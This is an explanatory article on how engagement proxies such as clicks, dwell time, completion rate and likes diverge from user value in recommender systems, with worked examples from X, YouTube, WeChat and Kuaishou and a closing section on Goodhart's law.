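# Choosing engagement proxies for recommender systems: how far clicks, dwell time and completion rate can diverge from user value, and how to measure it before launch

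## What do engagement signals stand in for?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a collection too large to look through. Recommenders fill YouTube's home page and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms now order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, many of them after years of showing posts in chronological order. Engagement here means something a user does with an item, such as clicking on it, liking it, commenting on it, or spending time reading or watching it.

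The people who build recommender systems usually want something harder to observe than engagement, such as users being glad they saw an item. Engagement is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes or reports in place of the objective that matters. That objective is called value, and people mean quite different things by the word.

### From candidate items to a ranked feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large recommender system to describe because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages. When a user opens the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. Machine-learning models predict how the user would engage with each post. Filters, some before the ranking and some after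 it, remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe. Finally, the software mixes in advertisements.

The ranking stage produces one probability per action for every post: the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K

Here p_k is the predicted probability of action k, w_k is the weight on that action, and S is the ranking score. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) points out that the platform can check its predicted probabilities against what users do, but setting the weights requires a judgement about how much each action is worth, which can't be determined from click logs.

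In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 it published new weights and cut the reply to 5. The table applies both reply weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

| | Like (weight 0.5) | Repost (weight 1) | Reply (weight 13.5 or 5) | Score at 13.5 | Score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a provocative opinion | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.435 | 0.18 |
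| Post B, a friend's wedding photo | 24% | 4% | 1% | 0.295 | 0.21 |

At the old reply weight of 13.5, post A scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.435 and ranks first. Post B ranks first at the new weight, because the order flips when the reply weight drops below 6.5. The user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

The real score has many more terms. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the August release, lists weights of 20 for sharing a post by copied link, 4 for following the author, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not a count of past likes or reports. X added a comment to the code to correct readers who had immediately concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a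 thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

The sum can also include dwell time, which is how long a user stays on an item. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan approved of the 2023 formula because it apparently left out dwell time, which he thought rewarded trashy posts that people can't help staring at. By 2026 the formula included it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's unofficial walk-through of the newer code, lists a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of dwell. If the seconds enter the sum unscaled, a predicted 30 seconds adds 0.12, the same as the 24% chance of a like for the wedding photo. Narayanan also warned that platforms often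 adjust such weights, so any published list can go out of date.

Because the score is a sum, every action can substitute for every other at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. They treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranker in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding back amplification until a post was likely to draw some replies or quotes did reduce that advantage. Because this was a simulation, the results are stronger evidence about the formula than about X's live feed.

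It also depends on a reply being a sign of thought, which is open to doubt. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, observe that a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out more, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They fitted a statistical model to the behaviour of millions of Twitter users to estimate how strongly each action indicates that a user values a post. They found that a repost was better evidence than a reply, and a reply better evidence than a click. X, however, gives a reply five times the weight of a repost. Either X disagrees with Milli, Belli and Hardt about what a reply reveals, or it wants replies for reasons that have little to do with whether the reader values the post.

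### Four places where a metric can be the objective

"The platform maximizes clicks" can mean four things, and Cunningham and colleagues separate them.

| Level | What the company does with the metric | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judges the whole company, or a team, by the total | Daily active users, revenue |
| Holdback goal | Judges a team by comparing users who received its changes with users who did not, typically over 6–12 months | Change in daily active users |
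| Launch metric | Decides whether to release a single change, typically after 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks or in items shown |
| Term in the ranking score | Orders the items for one user | Predicted probability of a click |

The two middle levels depend on random assignment, in which software randomly picks which users get the new version and which keep the old one. In large groups formed this way, age, taste and mood average out to nearly the same, so any sizeable difference that appears afterwards, called the treatment effect, must come from the change. Comparing heavy users with light users would not isolate that effect, because the two groups already differed before the change. A holdout is a group from which a company withholds a change for months or years.

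A proxy can fail at one of these levels and do well at another. When it is a term in the ranking score, the software searches well over a thousand posts for those with the highest predictions, and if some posts draw clicks without being worth reading, the search will find them. When it is a launch metric, teams use it to compare two rankers, and it fails if it favors the worse one.

A Facebook experiment is an example of the second failure. The company removed most of its quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking score for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items. Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years they were less active than everyone else. Reviewers who looked at only one month of activity before launch would have recommended dropping the clickbait terms.

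Using the same proxy to build a ranker and to evaluate it is probably the worst arrangement. If a team builds a ranker to raise clicks and then tests only whether clicks went up, a positive result can't show whether those clicks had any value to users.

### What "value" can mean

Milli and colleagues argue that designers must say what they value before anyone can measure it. People give at least four answers.

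Momentary satisfaction is how a user feels about an item on seeing it. Platforms measure it with item-level surveys, which ask a random sample of viewers about one item they have just seen. YouTube asks what viewers thought of a video, and Instagram asks whether a short clip was entertaining or funny. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper already used such surveys.

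Considered judgement is what the user would say about the item on reflection, and it is what "value" means here when unqualified. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues for this standard most plainly in *Long-Term User Value* (2025). It wants recommenders to serve people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and holds that engagement is not enough to show that a recommendation does so. The institute regards the settings that users choose for themselves as the most robust evidence, but a setting may reflect the default at least as much as the user's considered judgement. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when they had to switch it off.

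Retention, or whether users keep coming back, is the signal companies rely on most. The number of daily active users is at the top of the hierarchy above, and the workshop's participants ranked types of engagement by how much each contributes to long-term retention. Retention appeals to companies because they can count every user's returns without surveying anyone, and because returning users bring in revenue.

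The broadest answer is well-being, meaning whether people's lives go better. European law partly reflects this view. The Digital Services Act, as Bekavac and Mayer summarize it, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to public health and to minors, among others, and names recommender design as a factor in those risks. Well-being is hard for a ranking team to use because ranking changes hardly affect it. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of a ranking change on such broad measures below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

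The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. For many quantities, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If people rate their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about that size. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a large change in its ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. A small average effect can still hide a large effect on a few people, so such results don't prove that feeds are harmless.

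Considered judgement and well-being are hard to measure, so companies often choose retention as the long-run metric by which they want to judge every change. But retention is a proxy too. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform", and a log of visits cannot establish that a visit was an active choice. Someone who opens the app out of habit forty times a day, and wishes it were ten, still counts as retained. The Knight-Georgetown Institute treats regret and a reported loss of self-control, among meaningful numbers of users, as signs that a design fails its users' long-term preferences, yet users who report either may still return every day. How much of retention is habit is an empirical question. Still, predicting retention well shows only that a short-run signal is a good proxy for another proxy.

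### Two ways for proxy and value to part

Suppose a company tests a new ranker against its current one and watch time rises by 0.3 standard deviations. If users' considered ratings of what they watched rise by 0.1, value has risen less than the proxy, which is a shortfall. If the ratings fall by 0.1, value has fallen while the proxy rose, which is a reversal. In a shortfall, the launch still helps, but the company overestimates the gain, which matters when the gain has to outweigh a drawback elsewhere. In a reversal, the launch does harm while the dashboard shows an improvement.

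A proxy normally tracks value imperfectly. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means perfect lockstep. If a proxy and value have a correlation of 0.2 and the relation is roughly a straight line, items one standard deviation above average on the proxy will average only 0.2 standard deviations above average on value. A correlation that low is realistic, since one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that even the models it built to predict answers to item-level surveys typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers.

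Engagement and user value can also move in opposite directions, though this may be less common. In 2018, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg described a pattern that could cause this. He wrote that people engage more with posts as they get closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. A ranker that increases engagement by finding more such posts makes people like what they see less.

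Mathematicians have studied a similar distinction in work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure and ξ the discrepancy, and examines how the average of G among cases where M exceeds a threshold m changes as m rises. In its weak case, that average stays below a ceiling that is lower than the best possible value, and in its strong case it falls to the minimum. Both cases describe what happens when the measure is pushed to its limit.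 A real ranker pushes it only part of the way, and a company can suffer a shortfall or a reversal long before reaching that limit.

### Three stages before launch

"Before deployment" covers everything that happens before a company gives the candidate ranker to all its users, and the evidence arrives in three stages.

Analysts first estimate offline how a candidate ranker would have performed, using logs of what the current ranker showed and how people responded. No user sees the new ranking, so the work is safe and needs few resources. But the logs cover only the items that the current ranker showed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the correlation between engagement and quality among those items can differ from the correlation across all available items.

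A company can also ask people directly to judge items, either by showing them to a small panel or by surveying a sample of ordinary users. Both methods reach few people, and the answers change with the wording of the question.

Last, the company runs a live test. It randomly assigns perhaps 1% of users to the candidate ranker and compares them with users who keep the current one. This exposes a small group to the new ranking before the full launch. The test records real behaviour under real conditions, usually for a week or two, whereas the holdbacks that measure retention run for six months or more. The company can also ask both groups how satisfied they are, but Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes move the answers too little for a test to detect reliably.

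## What do clicks, dwell time and completion rate get wrong, and how are they gamed?

### Clicks

Users decide whether to click an item before seeing its content, based on its title, thumbnail and position on the screen. A high click rate is therefore evidence about those three things, and only indirectly about the content.

Screen position is the easiest of them to correct for. Suppose users look at the first slot 90% of the time and the fifth slot 30% of the time. If 9% of users click on the item in the first slot, that is 10% of the users who saw it. If 4% click on the item in the fifth slot, that is about 13% of the users who saw it, so the lower item is more appealing. Engineers call this correction inverse propensity weighting because they divide each click by the chance (the propensity) that the user saw the item.

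Click-through rate (clicks divided by showings) also depends on the audience. According to the trade news site PPC Land, a video's rate predictably falls as the video spreads beyond a channel's core fans. A video that only fans have seen can therefore have a higher click-through rate than one that has succeeded with strangers.

Even a perfectly corrected click rate would still measure how people respond to an item's title and thumbnail, which the creator controls. This leads to clickbait, where the title or thumbnail promises something the item doesn't deliver.

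YouTube found that maximizing clicks can reward bad recommendations. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, the team was using machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose fast. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) retells his example of the problem. A user searches for footage of a recent fight and clicks on a thumbnail of a knockout punch, but the video is of a man in his living room talking about the punch. The user goes back and tries other videos until the sixth one shows the fight. YouTube has then logged six views, whereas a good first recommendation would have produced one.

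On March 15, 2012, YouTube began choosing recommendations by watch time instead of views. Daily views fell by about 20%, but Goodrow said that just as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose significantly. Some creators called YouTube to complain that their views, and therefore their advertising income, had dropped dramatically. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

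The change also hurt the "Reply Girls", who posted irrelevant responses to popular videos under suggestive thumbnails, but Goodrow told WNYC Studios that it was not just a reaction to them. According to its help page, YouTube still uses whether viewers choose to click as one of its signals.

There is limited evidence that viewers were better off. In a post to creators, YouTube took the extra viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, but the new ranker was built to increase viewing, which also gave YouTube more chances to show advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later YouTube post for a long-term increase in retention, but that post reports the 20% drop in views and gives no retention figure. The best evidence comes from Goodrow, who was in charge of the system and said that visitor numbers held steady. If he was right, YouTube lost a fifth of its views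 without driving people away. That suggests the lost views were worth little, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of the added hours.

According to the same post, some creators soon responded by making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share, and others made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they were wasting their effort, because it was optimizing how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

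### Dwell time

Dwell time correctly scores the fake fight video low, because people leave it within seconds. But it only measures how long an item stayed open. A reader may stay on an article because it is good, because a confusing paragraph takes three attempts to understand, or because the phone was left on a table with the screen on. Long items also collect more seconds than short ones, whether or not they are better.

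*Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tries to correct some of this in Top Stories, an article feed in the Chinese app WeChat. Nearly 19% of clicks there led to visits of less than 15 seconds, and nearly 15% led to visits of more than 200 seconds. The paper assumes that a reader gets almost nothing from an article in the first few seconds, and that after several minutes each extra second adds little.

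Their first correction counts a click as a "valid read" if it lasts longer than 15 seconds. That cut-off alone would discard much of the evidence about people who seldom click and items that take ten seconds to read. They therefore also accept a shorter click if the user has clicked on fewer than seven items in the past week, or if it lasted longer than the shortest tenth of past clicks on that item. They always reject clicks under five seconds.

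Their other correction, normalized dwell time, changes how much each second counts:

T_N = A / (1 + e^(−(T − 15)/20)) − B

T is the dwell time in seconds, and the constants A = 2.319 and B = 0.744 set the scale. The curve is steepest at 15 seconds and nearly flat beyond about 200. A 15-second read gets a weight of 0.42, a 60-second read 1.35 and a 200-second read 1.57. A ten-minute read counts just under four times as much as a 15-second one, whereas it would count 40 times as much if the software used raw seconds.

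In a seven-day live test on nearly 5 million users, the full method raised the click-through rate by 2.6%, while dwell time fell. Xie and colleagues had expected the fall and don't regard it as a loss, since they want readers to get information efficiently "rather than be stuck in our system". But they didn't ask any readers whether that happened, and a feed with more clickbait would also produce more clicks and less reading. The main evidence against that explanation is that the shortest visits got longer, while the longest ones got shorter.

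When time spent is rewarded, creators add long introductions or spread one piece of news over ten paragraphs. They can also promise a result in the title and hold it back until the end. PPC Land quotes the YouTube director Beaupré describing a viewer who stays with a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Normalized dwell time removes the reward for stretching a five-minute read to ten minutes, but it increases the reward for keeping a disappointed reader from second 10 to second 20, because the curve is steepest there.

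YouTube ran into the same problem. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was working on "quality watch time" but hadn't settled how it would work. The later YouTube post describes "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in a survey. Since most viewers never see a survey, a model predicts the missing ratings.

### Completion rate

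Take a 10-second video that someone watches to the end, and a 120-second video that the same person leaves after 60 seconds.

| | 10-second video | 120-second video | Which one ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 10 s | 60 s | The long one, by 6 to 1 |
| Completion rate | 100% | 50% | The short one, by 2 to 1 |

Completion rate favors short videos because finishing one takes little commitment and may happen before the viewer has decided whether to leave. Watch time favors long videos, since a 10-second video can't add more than 10 seconds however much the viewer loves it. Part of that bias comes from counting watch time per item. A viewer who watches six 10-second videos spends as much time as one who watches a single one-minute video, so a platform that adds up watch time over the whole session has less reason to prefer long videos.

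The usual correction compares each view with other views of videos of similar length. Suppose people watch 10-second videos for 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and 120-second videos for 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 25. A 10-second view of the short video is then (10 − 8)/3 = 0.67 standard deviations above average, and a 60-second view of the long one is (60 − 40)/25 = 0.8 above, so the long video ranks slightly higher. If the average for 120-second videos were 50 seconds, the long video would score only 0.4 and rank lower.

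This duration-adjusted watch time can't distinguish between viewers who finish a video. If 70% of viewers finish a 10-second video, all of them get the same score, whether they were delighted or just slow to swipe. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, mention an approach called counterfactual watch time, which estimates how long someone would have kept watching if the video hadn't ended. Nobody can observe that time, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the model. Xie and colleagues object to relative measures for another reason. A minute of a person's time is worth the same to them whatever they watch, and a score that only compares similar items discards how many minutes they were willing to give.

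In 2021 a creator asked Goodrow which was better, half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. That is 2.5 minutes at 50% against 3 minutes at 30%. According to Tubefilter (2021), he answered that it depends on the viewer and the video, because some people can watch a small slice and be satisfied. (Creators call the share watched "retention", which has nothing to do with whether users return to the platform.)

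The simplest way to game completion rate is to make very short clips. Another is to make the last frame run so smoothly into the first that viewers start watching again before they notice. A 5-second clip that plays three times has 15 seconds of watch time and a completion rate of 300%, unless the platform caps the rate at 100% or counts only the first play. It has also become easier to inflate public view counts with loops. PPC Land reports that since March 31, 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short, its format for brief videos, starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. The change didn't directly affect what creators earn.

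### Watching what you do not want

Zou and colleagues use "tolerance" to describe what happens when someone opens an item out of curiosity, realizes it isn't what they wanted, and carries on for a while anyway. This counts as a success when measured by clicks and a partial success when measured by dwell time.

The study began with two surveys on CSDN, a Chinese community for software developers, which received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the second, 59% of respondents said they felt frustrated, annoyed or cheated of their time when they spent a long time on something and then found it uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening. The 70% figure deserves little weight because people are poor at predicting what would make them quit an app, and a yes-or-no question about an annoying experience encourages them to answer yes.

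Next they looked at behaviour logs from the shopping platform Taobao and the short-video app Kuaishou. On Taobao, they treated a click as tolerance if the user didn't go on to save the product, put it in the cart or buy it. On Kuaishou, they treated a view as tolerance if the user watched a smaller share of the video than that user's average. They measured tolerance in one week and checked whether activity fell in the next, for about 143,500 Taobao users and 26,500 Kuaishou users in each of two periods. On both platforms, users with more tolerance were more likely to become less active.

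Some of the Taobao result could be an artefact, because the study measured tolerance by the number of clicks without follow-up and activity by the number of clicks. Someone with an unusually busy first week would score high on tolerance and then show a decline just by returning to normal. The Kuaishou analysis is less exposed to this problem because it used a share instead of a count, but people who are losing interest in an app for any reason will probably both cut videos short and come back less.

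The four live experiments give stronger evidence about cause. They ran on one recommendation list in a Chinese video service with tens of millions of active users. The service had been training its ranker to treat every click as a positive example. In the experiments, a click counted as a full positive example only if the viewer then watched a larger share of the video than their own average. Two experiments treated the remaining clicks as negative examples, and the other two treated them as positive examples with less weight. Each experiment gave the new ranker to 80,000 users for seven days. The main outcome was next-day retention, the share of one day's users who were active again the next day.

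| Experiment | Shorter viewings count as | Next-day retention | Days on which retention fell | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | +0.67% | 2 of 7 | −1.18% |
| 2 | Negative | +0.36% | 2 of 7 | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weakly positive | +0.15% | 2 of 7 | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weakly positive | +0.58% | 1 of 7 | −1.77% |

Zou and colleagues call the gains significant but give no confidence intervals, and the daily changes in retention range from −1.82% to +2.70%. In a rough check that treats each day as an independent measurement, none of the four experiments is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. The 28 days combined are significant, with an average gain of about 0.5% and a standard error of about 0.2%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same users appear on all seven days of an experiment. The daily figures for experiment 4 also average 0.78%, not the stated 0.58%.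 A small gain in next-day retention still looks more likely than not.

The reason dwell time fell is less clear. Zou and colleagues suggest that the new ranker removed viewing that people didn't enjoy. But their threshold is a share of the video, with no adjustment for length, and people tend to finish a larger share of short videos. The ranker may simply have learned to recommend shorter videos, which would reduce dwell time even if people had enjoyed everything they watched before. A satisfaction survey of both groups could have helped separate these explanations, but the experiments didn't include one.

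### Likes, comments and shares

Likes, comments and shares have an advantage over clicks because they usually come after a person has seen at least some of the item. But a small fraction of users often supplies most of them, so a ranker that relies on likes mainly learns the tastes of the people who give them.

The actions are also ambiguous in different ways. A like takes one tap and doesn't show what the user liked. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, where the user may like the awards, the artist or the dress. A comment takes longer to write but can be hostile. A share shows what someone wants other people to see. Participants in their workshop had often found that heavily shared items are of lower quality, especially when they spread mostly through reshares of reshares.

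One correction is to adjust for each person's habits. YouTube gives little weight to shares from someone who shares every video they watch, even those they rate one or two stars.

Creators can ask for all three actions directly, for instance by ending a video with a question for the comments. Copying takes even less effort. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Christian, African American and Native American audiences. Cunningham and colleagues report that they mainly reposted copied content that had high engagement. Users can also abuse negative actions by reporting or blocking posts to push them down for everyone else. Some platforms cap how much these signals count, or give each user a trust score.

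Workshop participants generally agreed that actions which take more effort or show clearer intent do more for long-term retention. They ranked long comments above short ones and reposts with added text above bare reposts. Their other examples were bookmarking an item, following its creator and registering for an event.

There are good reasons to expect this. People rarely write three sentences or fill in a form by accident, so effort filters out idle taps. Some of these actions also give users a reason to return, because they bookmark things they plan to come back to and will see the next video from a channel they follow. But the pattern could also arise because people who write long comments are already attached to the platform and would have returned anyway. In that case, a ranker that promoted long comments would get more of them without bringing more users back.

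Telling these explanations apart takes many large, long experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for choosing the weights that maximize retention. The only public evidence they cite for the value of effort is YouTube's 2012 change, which was about watch time. Anger also makes people put in effort. A furious three-sentence reply may well predict that its writer will return the next day to continue the argument, even if the writer wasn't glad to have seen the post.

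### Creators who can choose quality or bait

Real creators mix good work with clickbait. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies how creators would choose that mix in a game where they compete to have their items shown.

Each creator makes one item with quality q and bait b. In the simplest version of the model, three formulas describe the results.

- Engagement, which the platform maximizes, is q + b.
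- The user's benefit is q − b/t + α. Here t is the user's tolerance for bait, and α is the benefit of an item that took no effort at all.
- The creator's cost is q + γb, with γ between 0 and 1, so bait is cheaper than quality.

The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement among those that wouldn't leave that user worse off. A creator earns 1 if the user sees the item, minus the cost of making it. Immorlica and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing strategy alone.

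One study finds that quality and bait rise together. A creator first adds bait, which takes little effort, until any more would make users leave. To add more bait after that, the creator has to improve quality enough to keep them. This would explain why good videos also have clickbait titles.

Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than picking items at random. Suppose there are two creators, bait takes no effort to add (γ = 0), and all users have t = 1 and α = 1. An item of quality q can then carry bait of q + 1 before users leave, and every creator goes to that limit. The user's benefit is q − (q + 1) + 1 = 0, whatever the quality. If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to make any effort, and the user would get 1. If it could rank by quality alone, the winning item would have an average quality of 2/3 and no bait, and the user would get 1.67. Immorlica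 and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse for users than random choice when all users have the same tolerance and α is positive.

Ranking by engagement can even reduce total engagement. When users differ widely in their tolerance for bait, each creator targets one group and invests little because that group is the only one they can hope to win. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which total engagement is lower than it would be under ranking by quality. In the simplest version of their model, this can't happen when users are all alike.

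Immorlica and colleagues also find that when users are alike, making bait harder to produce lowers the average quality of what they consume, because creators still need bait to compete and have less effort left to put into quality. They therefore suggest, more debatably, that platforms publish their ranking formulas to save creators the effort of working out how to game them.

But in this model, quality isn't the same as the user's benefit. In the example above, raising γ from 0 to 0.5, which means bait takes more effort to produce, cuts the average quality that users consume from 0.67 to 0.14 but raises their average benefit from 0 to 0.08. Users benefit more because creators sometimes use less bait than users would accept.

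These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Users know how much an item will benefit them before they consume it, and never consume one that would leave them worse off, which rules out the deception that made the fight video work. The comparison with random choice also depends on users being alike. With two types of user, Immorlica and colleagues find cases where ranking by engagement does better than random choice and cases where it does worse.

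A test of the link between quality and bait used survey data from 1,730 Twitter users who had rated posts in their feeds. It measured bait by the anger in a post and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the result could equally mean that anger attracts likes.

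Despite these objections, creators do respond to the ranker that determines most of their audience. Testing a new ranker on 1% of users barely changes creators' incentives, so the test measures how the new ranker performs on items made for the old one. If the new ranker rewards an easy trick, creators will have little reason to use that trick until after launch.

### Teams that game their own launch metric

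Product teams have their own incentives to game metrics, because whether their work goes live often depends on a short-run metric. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, where one participant described "metric gaming".

Suppose a company finds in its past experiments that changes which raised engagement at 7 days also raised it at 60 days, so it starts judging new changes by the 7-day figure. A team then sends users a notification every seven days, and the metric goes up because users open the app on day 7. In the past experiments, people may have come back on day 7 because the product had become more useful to them, which would also have brought them back on day 60. The notification produces the day-7 visit without making the product more useful.

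The participant offered this as an example of what can happen, and Sigerson and colleagues don't tie it to a particular company. It can happen without bad intent. They report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. If a platform uses the same metric to decide thousands of launches, some of the changes that pass will have raised it through a shortcut that nobody noticed.

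Workshop participants generally agreed that a short-run metric predicts long-run results only for the kind of change the company has checked it on. A relationship that held for ranking changes can badly mislead a team testing notifications. In the seven-day example, a reviewer could count only visits that didn't start from a notification, or look at engagement on day 10 as well as day 7.

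## How far can a correlated proxy drift from value once a ranker optimizes it?

### Picking the best of many items

A ranker that picks items with the highest proxy scores will gain less value than those scores suggest, even if no creator or team games the proxy. Suppose a ranker shows the user whichever of n items has the highest proxy score. Suppose also that proxy and value are jointly normal with correlation r, which means that both follow bell curves and that the relation between them is a straight line with even scatter around it. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the chosen item's expected value is r times its expected proxy score.

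| Items to choose from | Expected proxy of the chosen item | Expected value if r = 0.5 | Expected value if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.65 |

If a proxy is positively correlated with user value, a ranker choosing from 1,000 candidates finds better items on average than one choosing from 10. But the gap in value between the item it picks and the best candidate also grows. At a correlation of 0.2, that gap widens from 1.2 to 2.6 standard deviations.

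*Photons = Tokens* (2026) treats the proxy as value plus independent noise and splits the proxy's gain into two parts. If both quantities use the same units, a share r² of the gain is real and the rest is noise. At r = 0.5, three-quarters of the gain is noise. (The share is r² here, while the table uses r, because noise also makes the proxy's standard deviation larger than that of value.)

Selection weakens the correlation too. With r = 0.5 in the jointly normal case, the correlation among the top 1% of items by proxy is only 0.18, because those items have similar proxy scores but still differ a lot in value. Yet their average value is 1.3 standard deviations above the overall average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for this pattern, in which the correlation fades towards zero while value keeps rising. A weak correlation at the top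 of a feed therefore doesn't show that the proxy does harm there.

### How a little bait reverses the result

Value can also fall as selection gets stricter, even when very few items are bad. Suppose 99% of items are ordinary. Their proxy scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their value is half the proxy score plus random noise with a variance of 0.75. The other 1% are bait, with a mean proxy score of 3, the same standard deviation, and a value of −2.

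The correlation between proxy and value is 0.5 among the ordinary items and 0.41 among all items, so the bait lowers it only slightly. The bait has a clear effect when a ranker picks only items with a high proxy.

| The ranker shows items with a proxy above | Share of all items | Bait among them | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 6% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 27% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 79% | −1.23 |

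The proxy keeps rising as the ranker becomes more selective, but average value peaks at about 0.62, when the ranker shows the top 11% of items. When it shows only the top 2%, users do about as well as they would with items picked at random.

An ordinary quality check could easily miss this. An analyst who reads 100 randomly chosen items has a 37% chance of finding no bait. Among 100 items with a proxy value above 2, about 27 would be bait. Checking the items the candidate ranker would put at the top is therefore much more informative than checking a random sample of the catalogue.

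### Why extreme errors matter most

Writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", which is now known as Goodhart's law (quoted in Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). The examples above show that the correlation can fade harmlessly or the average value can fall below zero. Which of these happens depends mostly on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount.

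If errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3% exceed two standard deviations and only 0.003% exceed four. If they follow a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a constant, such as eight, however large the error already is. Watch time could plausibly have power-law errors, since someone who falls asleep with autoplay on can add eight hours to the log.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how the average value of the goal changes as selection on the measure becomes stricter. In every case in this table, the errors are independent of the goal.

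| Goal | Errors in the measure | Average goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential, a thicker tail than a bell curve | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the overall average |
| Power law | Power law | Keeps rising if the goal has the thicker tail |

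The fall in the third row happens because nearly all extreme scores come from extreme errors. These errors are unrelated to the goal, so choosing the top scores ends up like choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot this effect for a measure whose overall correlation with the goal is above 0.99999.

The drift can be worse when errors depend on the goal, as they do with bait. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Stricter selection then lowers the average goal without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe another case where a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster, so tail thickness alone isn't enough to judge the danger when errors depend on the goal.

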